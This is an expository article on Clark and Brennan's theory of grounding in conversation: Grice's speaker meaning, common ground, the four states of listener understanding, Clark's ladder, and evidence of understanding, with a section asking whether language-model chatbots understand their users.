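# Clark and Brennan's levels of grounding: what it takes to understand a speaker, and whether machines do

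## Background: meaning, common ground and two senses of grounding

In the psychology of language, grounding is the process by which people in a conversation work together to establish that the listener has understood what the speaker said. Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, developed the idea in the 1980s with colleagues including Edward Schaefer and Susan Brennan. It builds on older philosophy about what it is to mean something and what it takes for two people to know something together. Researchers now also apply it to chatbots, to ask whether a program that answers fluently has understood the user.

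Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, give an example of how a listener can fail to understand. Ann says "She's leaving" to Bob, and means that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may be distracted and not notice that Ann has spoken. He may notice but mishear, and think she said "She's sleeping". Or he may hear every word correctly but take "she" to be Diane, or think that Connie is leaving her husband. In each case Ann carries on as if Bob knew that Connie was leaving her job, and whatever they say next builds on that mistake. These three failures, together with success, correspond roughly to the four states of a listener that Clark and his colleagues numbered 0 to 3.

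Misunderstanding is the hardest of the failures to define. Bob hears Ann clearly and his English is good, but he misses what she meant, and explaining what he missed takes some work.

### Speaker meaning

Most later work starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's account in *Meaning* (1957), which separates two uses of the verb "to mean". In the first, spots mean measles, and if the patient turns out not to have measles, then the spots didn't mean it after all. In the second, three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this when the conductor has made a mistake. Only the rings come from somebody who meant something by them.

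Meaning something requires more than trying to make an audience believe it. If a man leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B, he does not mean by this that B is the murderer. Requiring that the audience be able to recognize the intention excludes this case, but it is still not enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and wants her to see that he wants this. Yet he has not told her that John is dead, since the sight of the head is enough to convince her.

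Grice found the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would have made Mr X suspicious even if he had found it by accident, so the man's intention makes no real difference to its effect. If the man draws the same scene instead, Mr X learns nothing from it unless he thinks the man is trying to inform him of something and not just doodling. The man therefore means something by the drawing but not by the photograph. A speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to affect an audience and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. Grice added that the recognition must give the audience a reason, not merely act as a cause. A grunt intended to make someone blush would not mean anything if the person blushed automatically on recognizing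 that intention.

Listeners have to infer what a speaker means in this sense. They presume that the speaker intends what people normally convey with those words, and when in doubt they turn to the context. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Grice did not think that speakers usually form a conscious plan before they speak. He held that we judge the intentions behind people's words in much the same way as those behind their other actions.

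A speaker's words may conventionally mean something other than what the speaker means, or something less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". The sentence means only that he has not been convicted so far. In many settings, though, someone who says it implies that the man has committed at least one crime and will probably be convicted. A listener who takes away only the fact about convictions has understood the sentence but not what the speaker meant by it.

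Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), recount the objections to Grice's definition of what a speaker means. Peter Strawson and John Searle produced counterexamples, which led to minor repairs. Stephen Schiffer then showed that a determined critic could in principle find a new counterexample to any repair with a finite number of steps. His remedy made the definition depend on what speaker and audience mutually know, including what effects people intend particular utterances to have.

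### Common ground

Common ground is what the partners in a conversation both know or assume, with each believing that the other does too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows, so her visit is not common ground between them. It would have been if she had sent one email addressed to both.

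Each partner has to believe more about the other's beliefs than one would think, as Clark and Marshall show with a story about a cinema, the Roxy. Ann and Bob read the early edition of the newspaper together and discuss its listing of *A Day at the Races* at the Roxy that night. The late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later picks up the same paper, sees the correction and Bob's circle, and realizes that he has no way of knowing she has seen them. Then she asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy that night.

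Ann knows which film it is, and she knows that Bob knows, but her question is still likely to fail. Bob thinks she is going by the early edition, so he will probably take her to be asking about *A Day at the Races*. Clark and Marshall then change the story so that Bob does know what Ann knows, and show that the question can still fail one level higher, first with a blue pencil mark and then with a mirror. They could go on like this forever. Taken literally, this means Ann would have to check an endless list of conditions before using a simple phrase, yet people produce such phrases in a few seconds. Even the first four levels contain 30 separate propositions for two people and over 11,000 for a group of ten, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

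The philosopher David Lewis had already published a way out in his 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis's term was "common knowledge", and Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, stresses that the definition is about reasons to believe things and not about mental states. Something is common knowledge in a group if there is a state of affairs, the basis, that meets three conditions:

1. Each member has reason to believe that the basis holds.
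2. The basis indicates to each member that they all have reason to believe it holds.
3. The basis indicates to each member the thing in question.

A basis "indicates" something to a person if having reason to believe that the basis holds would thereby give that person reason to believe the thing.

*Common Ground* (Stalnaker 2002) illustrates this with two Californians who are sitting in a room one evening when all the lights go out. The basis is the sudden darkness, and the proposition is that the power has failed. By conditions 1 and 3, each has reason to believe that the power has failed. Now suppose each also has reason to think that the other draws the same conclusions from the same evidence. Since the darkness indicates to each that the other has noticed it, it also indicates that the other has reason to believe the power has failed. So each has reason to believe that the other has reason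 to believe it. If Rᵢp stands for "person i has reason to believe p", we start with Rᵢp, and repeating this step gives RᵢRⱼp, then RᵢRⱼRᵢp, and so on without end.

Vromen points out that Lewis never formally proved the step that relies on shared standards of inference, so it has to stand as an extra axiom. The economists Cubitt and Sugden later derived it from two further assumptions. Even so, the definition removes the endless checking, since the Californians only have to notice the dark and each other. Lewis described the levels as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning" (quoted in Clark 1996, in the chapter *Common ground*).

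The philosopher Robert Stalnaker applied the idea to conversation. In the simplest version of his account, a proposition is common ground when everyone in the conversation believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. A speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common ground. The account also allows common ground to include things that the partners merely assume for the time being or openly pretend. An assertion adds its content to the common ground unless somebody rejects it.

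Theorists still dispute whether real people have beliefs at every one of these levels, and some stop at three. The *Common Ground in Pragmatics* entry objects that one common argument for further levels shows at most that people are entitled to each further belief, not that they hold it. Clark prefers Lewis's version with an explicit basis, which people can plausibly keep in mind.

Whichever version is right, nobody can inspect the common ground directly. Each partner acts on their own estimate of it, and the estimates can differ without either person noticing. Clark imagines looking at a shell on the beach with his son. He assumes they both take it for a snail shell, while his son assumes they both take it for a conch. They discover the error only later, when Clark asks "What did you think of the snail shell?" and his son replies "What snail shell?"

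### Uptake

Stalnaker's rule for assertions assumes that the listener has understood them. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin had looked at what happens when the listener has not understood. He was interested in things people do by speaking, such as promising, warning, or naming a ship. In *How To Do Things with Words*, lectures published as a book in 1962, he observed that a speaker has not warned an audience unless the audience hears the words and takes them in a certain sense. Likewise, to have made a promise, a speaker normally needs an audience that hears the words and understands them as a promise. Austin called this effect on the audience "uptake".

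Uptake is a modest requirement, because Austin kept it separate from the further effects of speech. Ordering someone to do something differs from getting them to do it, and a person can understand a warning and still ignore it. Austin was less definite about whether an act has been performed when uptake fails. In one sentence he says the act has not been "happily, successfully performed", which might mean that a warning was given but went badly. Two sentences later, he says that a speaker cannot be said to have warned an audience that has not heard the warning.

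Clark's theory adopts this idea and extends it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, note that "ask" has two senses. Ken can ask Julia "Are you coming?" and yet fail to ask her whether she is coming, because she couldn't hear him. Clark and Schaefer compare a contribution to a conversation with a handshake. Ann can shake a stick on her own, but she can't shake hands with Bob by pumping his hand while he is unconscious. They also add a requirement to Austin's uptake. Besides Bob understanding Ann, both must come to believe that he has understood her well enough for their current purposes. Until they do, what Ann said is not securely part of their common ground.

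### Two senses of grounding

Clark and Brennan use "to ground" to mean making what someone has said part of the common ground. The word has another use in debates about machines. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the question of how words connect to the things they stand for the "symbol grounding problem". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats his comparison between a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols and a person trying to learn Chinese, with no prior knowledge of it, from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more entries, so at some point the learner needs contact with something outside the language.

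For Harnad, that contact comes through the senses and the body. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) says that we can point to a cat and interact with it, but we can't do this with an "if". The problem therefore concerns only words that have referents, which he puts at 95 per cent or more of the vocabulary. In his view, ChatGPT has no direct connection of this kind.

Grounding between partners concerns two people and one utterance, and often takes seconds, whereas symbol grounding concerns a single speaker or system and its whole vocabulary. Either can occur without much of the other. Two people who have never seen an okapi can talk about okapis and satisfy each other that they have understood, though Harnad would insist that their word depends on other words they learned through their senses. A robot with a camera might reliably find a cup on hearing "cup" but never check whether it was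 the cup its owner meant.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that critics of language models, the programs that run chatbots, often combine several complaints under the broad claim that the models understand nothing. One complaint, about symbol grounding, is that the symbols have no tie to their referents. Another, about speaker meaning, is that the models have no communicative intentions. Resolving either complaint would not show whether a chatbot and its user establish that they have understood each other. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, argues that the models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because they work from text that already has meaning for people. One could accept that argument and still not know whether a chatbot ever checks what its user meant.

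The two kinds of grounding overlap in one respect, because understanding a speaker involves working out what their words refer to. Bob cannot understand "She's leaving" without working out that "she" is Connie. Anyone who thinks that a machine's words never refer to anything in the world will therefore doubt that it can understand a speaker, however carefully it checks that it has understood.

### Language models and chatbots

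A language model is a program trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well. Developers then usually train the model further to answer users helpfully. When someone types a message to a chatbot, the software joins it to the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, marks where each turn begins, and cuts the whole text into tokens. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and many take images and speech as well as text. As Harnad remarks, people know roughly how this works and still do not understand how it can do what it does. A typed message arrives exactly as the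 user wrote it, so mishearing like Bob's rarely comes up. But in an ordinary text chat, the model gets nothing from the user between messages, not even a nod or a puzzled look.

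## The four states of understanding

Clark and Schaefer first published the four states in 1987, in a paper called *Collaborating on contributions to conversation*. They repeated them in 1989, and Clark and Brennan carried them over almost word for word into their 1991 chapter. Suppose that A says something to B, and call the utterance u. B is then in one of these states:

- **State 0:** B did not notice that A uttered anything.
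- **State 1:** B noticed that A uttered something, but was not in State 2.
- **State 2:** B heard u correctly, but was not in State 3.
- **State 3:** B understood what A meant by u.

The four states depend on how many of three things B has done: noticed that someone has spoken, heard the words correctly, and understood what the speaker meant. In State 0, B has done none of them. The clauses beginning with "but" ensure that B is in only one state for any given words.

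Mishearing has no state of its own. When Bob hears "She's leaving" as "She's sleeping", he has noticed Ann speaking but has not heard her correctly, so he is in State 1, like a listener who caught only a murmur. If he hears every word but takes "she" to be Diane, he is in State 2, like a listener who has no idea who "she" is. The states classify listeners by how far they got in understanding the speaker, whether or not they know they fell short.

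### Barbara and the car

A listener can be in different states for different parts of the same utterance. Clark and Brennan show this with a recorded British conversation. Alan asks Barbara, "Now, um, do you and your husband have a j- car", stumbling just before the last word. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "Yeah", and Barbara answers "No".

On Clark and Brennan's reading, Barbara apparently thinks she is in State 3 for the first part of the question and in State 2 for the final phrase, "have a car". She has heard those words, since she can repeat them, but she isn't yet satisfied that she knows what Alan means by them. She wants to be in State 3 for the whole question, so she asks only about that phrase, and Alan can clear it up with a single word.

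I would not be certain about State 2 here, and their "apparently" is well placed.

The phrase is easy and Alan had just stumbled over it, so Barbara may only have been checking that she had heard him right. When a listener repeats a speaker's words, it is often unclear whether she is checking the words or asking what they mean. *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) reprints a conversation in which George mentions "a piece of spunyarn" and his partner says "Spunyarn?" George thinks his partner wants him to confirm the word, and replies "Spunyarn, yes". The partner then asks "What's spunyarn?", and George explains that it is like tarred rope. The second question shows that the partner had been in State 2. Barbara accepted Alan's "Yeah" and moved on, so we can't tell which she meant.

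Other replies show more exactly where the trouble is. In an example from Clark and Schaefer, one man asks another "how much does Norman get off", meaning time off work, and the other says "pardon". This puts him in State 1 for the whole question. If he had said "Norman who?", he would have shown that he had heard the name but did not know which Norman it was. A listener can also miss a single word. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, discuss a conversation in which Alan asks Beth whether she was there "when they erected the new signs". If Beth were unsure only of the verb, they suggest, she might ask "Did what to the new signs?" She would then be in State 1 for "erected" but would have heard the words around it.

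### What listeners believe about themselves

Clark and Brennan introduce their list by saying that the listener "may believe she is in one of these states". The word "believe" is apt because Barbara has only her own judgment of her understanding to help her decide whether to ask a question.

For State 0, however, the wording is odd. If Barbara hasn't noticed Alan say anything, she has no belief about his utterance, so she can't believe that she missed it. She can only realize this afterwards, perhaps when she sees Alan waiting and asks "Sorry, did you say something?" She might also catch the end of a sentence and realize that she missed the start because the kettle was boiling. Otherwise, only Alan or an onlooker can tell that she is in State 0.

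A listener can believe she is in State 3 when she is not. Clark and Schaefer give an example in which one speaker asks "who evaluates the property" and the other answers that it is the surveyor for the building society. The first speaker replies, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". The person who answered was in State 2 for the word "evaluates", but she believed she was in State 3, so she had no reason to ask for clarification. Barbara could get help because she knew what she hadn't understood, but here the questioner had to discover the problem from the answer.

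Clark and Schaefer say that State 3 ordinarily presupposes State 2, and State 2 presupposes State 1, but that a listener may sometimes believe he has understood without knowing precisely what the speaker said. At a noisy dinner, for example, a guest might catch only the word "salt", see an outstretched hand, and pass the salt. Strictly, the guest is in State 3, because its definition requires only that he understood what the speaker meant.

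A listener can even work out what a speaker is trying to say before the speaker has found the word for it. In a conversation that Clark and Brennan quote, one person says "That tree has, uh, uh", the other supplies "tentworms", and the first agrees.

### Clark's ladder and Allwood's feedback

Clark revised the scheme in his book *Using Language* (1996). In traditional theories of speech acts, a woman who calls "I'll be right there" to a customer makes a promise on her own, and the customer has no real part in it. Clark argues that communicative acts are joint acts, because a speaker cannot succeed in meaning something to someone unless that person joins in. He therefore describes what both people do, at four levels. Benotti and Blackburn explain the levels with Anna, who tells Barny to sit down:

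1. Anna produces some sounds for Barny, and he attends to them.
2. She presents a signal, in this case the words "sit down", and he identifies it.
3. She means something by the signal, and he recognizes what she means.
4. She proposes a joint project, that he sit down, and he considers it.

These actions begin and end together, and Anna performs each one to bring about the next. She gets Barny's attention so that he will hear her words, and she gets him to hear her words so that he will understand her. Clark calls this upward causality and pictures the levels as a ladder.

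The first three levels match the achievements behind States 1, 2 and 3. State 0 has no matching level because the levels describe actions, and in State 0 nothing has happened. Level 4 is new and covers what happens after understanding. The blog post *Informationalized conversation* quotes Clark on why this matters. Arthur, an academic, asks Beth, a prospective student, what modern poets she has been reading. He wants her to understand the question and answer it, but she could refuse to answer "even though she has understood".

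Descriptions of Level 4 differ on how much Beth must do to complete it. For Clark and Krych, the speaker has to get the listener to consider answering, so "I don't recall" and "I'll never tell" would both be enough. Benotti and Blackburn describe the listener's part as uptake of the proposal, which suggests that a refusal falls short. But Austin used "uptake" for hearing and understanding, which Clark places at Levels 2 and 3. If Beth told Arthur "I'll never tell", he would have uptake in Austin's sense even though she had refused his proposal.

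The numbering can also mislead because it differs between sources. *Grounding*, a set of lecture slides by Kruijff-Korbayová (2008), turns the ladder back into a list of states numbered 0 to 4. In the slides, a listener in State 0 has already noticed some communicative behaviour, whereas Clark and Schaefer's has noticed nothing.

Jens Allwood, a linguist at the University of Gothenburg, developed a similar four-level model, which Benotti and Blackburn date to 1995 and treat as independent of Clark's. Allwood had already worked on the signals that listeners send back to speakers, which *On the Semantics and Pragmatics of Linguistic Feedback* (Allwood, Nivre and Ahlsén, 1992) calls feedback. According to Allwood and Ahlsén (1999), feedback concerns whether a person is willing and able to continue the contact, perceive the message, understand it, and react to it in other ways.

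Clark and Schaefer's states leave out willingness. A man who turns away from a street preacher may hear and understand every word, but he is breaking off contact. Allwood's "contact" is therefore broader than noticing one utterance, and his "reaction" is broader than considering a proposal. The rows below show the closest equivalents, with questions that Benotti and Blackburn use to illustrate trouble at each level of the ladder.

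| How far the listener has got | Clark and Schaefer | Clark's ladder: the listener's part | Allwood and Ahlsén | A question that shows trouble here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has noticed nothing | State 0 | No level | No separate category | None |
| Has noticed the speaker | State 1 | Level 1: attends to the behaviour | Contact | "Are you talking to me?" |
| Has heard the words | State 2 | Level 2: identifies the signal | Perception | "What did you say?" |
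| Has understood | State 3 | Level 3: recognizes what the speaker means | Understanding | "The red or the blue jacket?" |
| Is dealing with the proposal | No state | Level 4: considers the proposal | Reaction | "Do I take the stairs up or down?" |

Clark did not always place "pardon" at the same level. In 1989, he took it to show that a listener had noticed the speaker but not heard the words. In 2004, Clark and Krych wrote that Beth might say "Pardon?" if she had failed to attend to Alan's voice, which is trouble at Level 1. The earlier version seems better, since anyone who says "pardon" knows that somebody has spoken. A listener who has noticed nothing doesn't reply, and the speaker has to work out what happened from the silence.

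### Upward completion and downward evidence

Clark attached two principles to the ladder. Under upward completion, nobody can complete a level without completing every level below it. Under downward evidence, evidence of success at one level is also evidence of success at the levels below. If Barny can take up Anna's proposal only by understanding it, Anna should be at least as confident that he understood it as that he took it up.

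Benotti and Blackburn give an example that tests both principles. Anna says "siéntate", Spanish for "sit down", and Barny, who knows no Spanish, repeats the word. His repetition is good evidence that he heard her, and therefore that he was attending, but it is no evidence that he understood. So far both principles hold, because Barny has completed the first two levels and the evidence for the second is also evidence for the first.

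Suppose that Barny sits down because his feet hurt. Anna sees him do what she asked and wrongly concludes that he understood her. Benotti and Blackburn think this unlikely, and point out that Anna's proposal would not be the reason he sat. Their answer preserves upward completion, since Barny never reached Level 4. It does less to support downward evidence, because Anna can't see why he sat. To count his sitting as uptake, she has to assume that he understood her, which is what she wanted to find out.

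Clark and Krych put the principle too strongly when they discuss Beth's answer. Beth asks "which new signs?", Alan explains that he means little notice boards, and she answers "no". They write that by answering she demonstrates that she has understood him, and that her answer "entails" that she has identified his words and attended to his voice. But "no" is a possible answer to almost any yes–no question. If Barbara had misheard Alan and thought he was asking whether she had a cat, her "No" would have sounded the same. The answer about the surveyor was more informative because it named somebody the questioner hadn't asked about. A reply is stronger evidence of understanding when a listener who had misunderstood would have been less likely to give it.

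A wrong answer can still be good evidence about the lower levels. Clark and Brennan quote a Marx Brothers exchange in which Groucho says "Ravelli, I want you to meet Mr. Jones" and Chico replies "Awright, where should I meet him?" Groucho is introducing Mr. Jones, but Chico thinks he is being asked to go and meet him. His reply shows that he misunderstood, though he could hardly have given it without hearing Groucho's words.

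The guest who passes the salt is a difficult case for upward completion. Taken strictly, the principle implies that he did not understand the request, because he never identified the words. That is hard to accept, and Clark and Schaefer had allowed for such cases in 1989. *Using Language* allows a more lenient reading, because it says that partners ground each level only well enough for their current purposes. On this reading, catching "salt" was enough for the guest. But how much he has to hear at Level 2 then depends on how much he needs in order to understand at Level 3, so the two levels are no longer separate requirements.

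Despite these limits, downward evidence still helps distinguish clarification requests from other questions. Benotti and Blackburn start from a test by Malte Gabsdil, who argued that a listener cannot acknowledge an utterance and then ask for it to be clarified. If Lara says "There's only two people in the class", it is odd to reply "Ok, two people?" But the test fails when a listener responds to a long direction with "Ok. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" This is a natural clarification request, because "Ok" might mean only that the listener heard the direction.

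Benotti and Blackburn therefore replace "Ok" with a phrase that shows success at the level in question. "Ok, I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" sounds strange and no longer works as a request to clarify the direction. Downward evidence explains why, since a person who has carried out a direction should already know what it meant.

### A 2026 taxonomy of misunderstanding

The ladder has only one level for understanding, although listeners can misunderstand in many ways. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, combines accounts from nine fields, including linguistics, social psychology and communication engineering. The result is a list of eleven mechanisms that operate at eight layers, which Abbaschian calls a descendant of Clark's ladder. The layers are:

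1. forming an intended meaning
2. estimating what the other person knows
3. putting the meaning into words
4. the medium that carries the message
5. settling what the words refer to and take for granted
6. working out what the speaker implies and which act she is performing
7. judging her motives and attitude
8. detecting and repairing trouble

A listener in State 2 can go wrong at several of these layers. In one recorded conversation, a mother asks Claire to "switch that off", meaning the television, but Claire thinks "that" refers to the oven alarm. In an invented case, a manager says "That would be very difficult" as a polite refusal. A colleague knows what the manager is talking about but takes the remark as a request for help with the difficulty. Clark and Schaefer would put both listeners in State 2, though each would need a different explanation to correct the misunderstanding.

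Abbaschian also defines misunderstanding formally. Let M be the meaning the speaker intended, M̂ the meaning the listener reconstructed, and d a measure of the difference between them. A misunderstanding occurs when d(M, M̂) ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest difference that would change the listener's actions, commitments or conclusions. A listener who pictures the wrong shade of blue has therefore misunderstood only if the shade affects one of these.

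The layers form a chain of probabilities, in which each layer's result depends on the results of earlier ones. Abbaschian adapts Clark's two principles to this chain. "Downstream inheritance" means that an error at one layer affects all later layers, even if they work correctly. "Upstream evidence" means that a correct reconstruction at the end is informative about every earlier layer. Abbaschian calls the analogy with the ladder partial. Clark's levels describe a single act, each presupposing the one below, whereas the layers are linked by probability. The estimate of what the other person knows is also outside the chain and influences several layers at once.

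This weaker, probabilistic form of the principles fits the difficult cases better. It allows for the dinner guest who missed most of the words in the noise but inferred the meaning. Likewise, Beth's "no" can make it more likely, but not certain, that she heard Alan correctly.

Abbaschian's scheme separates whether a misunderstanding exists from whether anyone has detected it. The accident at Tenerife on 27 March 1977 shows why this distinction is needed. In fog, the captain of an aircraft radioed that they were now at takeoff, meaning that the aircraft had begun its takeoff run. The controller took this to mean that it was waiting at the takeoff position. The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people died. In Clark and Brennan's 1991 terms, the controller was in State 2 for the crucial phrase but believed he was in State 3. Abbaschian traces the misunderstanding to the ambiguous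 wording, and adds that the radio and fog removed any visual check and that the exchange that followed did not clarify what the captain meant.

Abbaschian worries that misunderstandings will more often go undetected as AI agents write and read messages for people. In an imagined example, a head of state asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry but doesn't specify whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the more serious reading. The ministry's assistant then treats the letter as an order, and the minister takes the confident summary as a sign of urgency. Each step involves an ordinary misunderstanding, but no one asks what the head of state meant.

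Abbaschian applies the taxonomy to nine cases. Three come from documented events, one is a stylized account of a hospital handover, and five are invented. The cases illustrate how to use the categories but, as Abbaschian acknowledges, do not validate them. Validation would require independent coders to classify the same cases and compare their results.

The four states assume that the speaker means something definite, since state 3 requires the listener to understand what the speaker meant. In one of the invented cases, a manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager says this isn't what was needed but can't say what was. The request then changes to a call to the client, and later to a short summary for a meeting. When the manager first asked, there was nothing definite yet for the colleague to understand.

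## How partners show that they have understood

Suppose Ann says "She's leaving" and Bob understands her but gives no sign of it. He is in State 3, but to Ann he looks the same as someone who wasn't listening. If she carries on as though he knew about Connie's job, she is guessing. Clark's theory requires both of them to believe that he has understood, and Ann needs evidence to believe it.

### Why silence is not enough

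Most theories of conversation in the 1980s left this step out. According to Clark and Schaefer, these theories assumed that partners begin with some common ground, that they add to it as they talk, and that a speaker adds to it just by saying the right sentence at the right time. Clark and Schaefer rejected only the last assumption. In the philosopher Hans Kamp's theory, for example, each new sentence adds its content to a record of the conversation without any check that the listener took it as intended. Stalnaker and some researchers in artificial intelligence made the weaker assumption that an utterance enters the common ground unless there is evidence of trouble.

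The weaker assumption is more realistic, since people often speak up when they have missed something. But under it, speakers would take silence as understanding, and a listener in State 0 is silent too. A listener in State 2 who believes he is in State 3 also won't object. Clark and Brennan conclude that speakers who looked only for signs of trouble would often add things to the common ground with little justification. They think people also look for positive evidence of understanding.

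In one recorded conversation, a teacher is describing a pupil, and the other man starts to ask "what's his name then Charlie" while the teacher is still talking. The teacher carries on and never gives the name, and the other man lets it drop. Clark and Schaefer conclude that the other man failed to contribute his question to the conversation, because nothing shows that the teacher took it in, even though nobody objected to it.

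They call both of the older assumptions idealizations. Stalnaker mainly wanted to know what an assertion adds to the common ground once a listener has understood it, and the idealizations do little harm for that purpose. But they don't help us find out whether the listener has understood.

### Presentation and acceptance

In Clark and Schaefer's alternative, the contribution model, two people complete each contribution together in two phases. In the presentation phase, A offers B an utterance u, assuming that if B gives evidence e or something stronger, A can believe that B understands what A means by u. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence e′ that he believes he understands what A means by u, assuming that once A registers e′, A will also believe that B understands.

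In the exchange about Norman's time off, for example, A starts with "is it", breaks off, and asks "how much does Norman get off". This presentation already contains a repair, because B has to work out that "is it" no longer counts. B opens the acceptance phase with "pardon", which is evidence of trouble, so A repeats the question. B then says "oh", claiming to have understood it, and answers "only Friday and Monday". A says "m", and B continues.

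A has not managed to ask his question after the first attempt, because B needs it repeated. After the second, B apparently understands, but A can't yet know this. From B's "oh", A learns that B thinks he has understood, though B could be wrong. If B had then said "about six hundred pounds a month", A would have realized that B had misunderstood, and they would have needed several more turns to sort it out. B's actual answer fits the question, and A doesn't correct it. Clark and Schaefer place the end of A's contribution just before that answer begins, but the two men can recognize this only afterwards. The computer scientist David Traum later objected that this is awkward for a program that has to decide what to do next.

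"Pardon", the repeated question and "oh" are also small contributions, nested inside the larger one. Listeners can use these inner exchanges to check quite specific parts of what was said. For example, when one speaker asks what they should do about "this boy", the other says "Duveen?", hears "m", and then answers the original question.

Both partners are trying to reach what Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion, the mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for their current purposes. According to Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), the speaker looks for reliable evidence of understanding, and the listener tries to provide it.

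Lewis's account suggests how the partners can form a mutual belief without the endless levels of Ann and Bob's cinema story. Both men hear B say "oh", and each can assume that the other heard it, so the "oh" can serve as a basis for common knowledge, as the sudden darkness did for the two Californians. But it indicates to both only that B thinks he has understood.

### Five types of evidence

Clark and Schaefer list five main types of positive evidence, graded roughly from weakest to strongest:

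1. **Continued attention:** B keeps looking and listening, with no sign of trouble.
2. **The relevant next contribution:** B starts on whatever should come next, such as an answer.
3. **Acknowledgement:** B nods or says something like "uh huh".
4. **Demonstration:** B shows what he has taken A to mean, for example with a paraphrase.
5. **Display:** B repeats some or all of A's words exactly.

Clark and Schaefer's order, which ranks "uh huh" above a fitting answer, is open to question. In one example, a man asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry, and a woman says about a hundred miles. Clark and Schaefer find three pieces of evidence in her answer: she passed up the chance to ask for a repair, recognized that he had asked a question, and showed that she took it to be about distance. An "uh huh" provides only the first of these, and people can say it without listening. Clark and Schaefer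 themselves mention half-listening spouses and children, who may prompt the question "Are you really listening?" In 1991, Clark and Brennan described three common types of evidence without ranking them, and called the relevant next turn "an excellent piece of positive evidence".

Display's top rank is also doubtful. Barny could repeat "siéntate" without knowing any Spanish, so a paraphrase is usually better evidence that a listener has reached State 3. Display deserves the top rank when the exact words matter, as with a telephone number.

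### Why the exchange ever ends

Requiring positive evidence of understanding could lead to an infinite regress. Suppose A says "I'm leaving tomorrow" and B accepts this by saying "m". A could mishear that "m", so it seems A must accept it in turn, perhaps with another "m", which B must then accept, and so on.

Clark and Schaefer's answer is the strength of evidence principle. When one partner gives evidence of accepting an utterance, that evidence must itself be accepted, and the partners expect each new piece of evidence to be weaker than the last. In their example, someone gives the identification number of a book, "F six two". The listener repeats "F six two", which is a display. The first speaker accepts the repetition with "yes", an acknowledgement. The listener accepts the "yes" by moving on to "thanks very much". Because there are only five grades of evidence, a chain that weakens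 at every step must end within five steps, and Clark and Schaefer say that real chains rarely go beyond two or three.

Clark and Brennan stop the regress in another way, by arguing that some kinds of evidence are not separate presentations. A person who keeps listening has said nothing that needs its own acceptance, and a person who moves on to the next turn shows by doing so that they understood the last one. This explains why a chain can end, while the 1989 principle explains why it ends so soon. On either account, nobody confirms the last piece of evidence, and the partners settle for believing that they have understood each other well enough.

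### Effort and purpose

How much evidence people look for depends on how much effort it takes to get. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) proposed the principle of least collaborative effort, under which partners try to minimize their combined work from the start of a contribution until both accept it. They argued that older theories, in which a speaker chose the shortest phrase that would pick out the right thing, treated speakers as if they worked alone.

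This explains why speakers often say things they know are inadequate. They may lack the time to plan a better phrase, the full description may be too complex to take in at once, or they may not know what the listener will recognize. In one conversation, a speaker who is unsure of a name says "a man called Annegra?" with a rising tone and a short pause. The listener says "yeah, Allegra", and the story continues. Looking up the name beforehand would have taken more effort than letting the listener correct it. The same principle explains why speakers usually correct their own slips, since a correction by the listener takes extra turns, and why asking "Duveen?" is better than asking "What?", since the speaker then knows exactly what to confirm.

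People can also give false evidence of understanding to save effort. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who rejects a speaker's phrase risks offending the speaker, may reveal her own ignorance, and makes extra work for them both. She may therefore pretend to understand, hoping that the gaps will fill in later or won't matter.

The standard also depends on purpose. When a man tells a woman where he lives, she needs to understand him well if she is going to visit, but hardly at all if they are making small talk at a party. When exact words matter, people divide an address into short pieces and wait for the listener to confirm each one, or they explain the spelling, as one caller did when he said that half of his surname was "Omo like the detergent". Partners may also set different standards from each other. A father explaining a machine to his five-year-old may keep checking long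 after the boy is satisfied that he understands.

### How the medium changes the cost

The techniques available also depend on the medium. Clark and Brennan describe eleven costs that vary between media. The speaker bears two, planning and producing an utterance, and the listener bears two, receiving and understanding it. Both bear the other seven, which include delay, changing speakers, and making and repairing mistakes. An "okay" takes almost no effort on the telephone, where a listener can time it to fall in a pause, but in a typed conversation it may interrupt the other person's typing.

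Clark and Brennan use these costs to explain an experiment by the computer scientist Philip Cohen, in which tutors told students how to assemble a water pump. Over the telephone, a tutor would mention "a little plastic blue cap", wait for the student's "yep", and only then say where to put it. Tutors using keyboards tended to identify the part and say what to do with it in a single message. Changing speakers took more effort by keyboard, so they grounded larger pieces at a time. Clark and Brennan expect this to produce more misunderstandings, each of which takes more work to repair.

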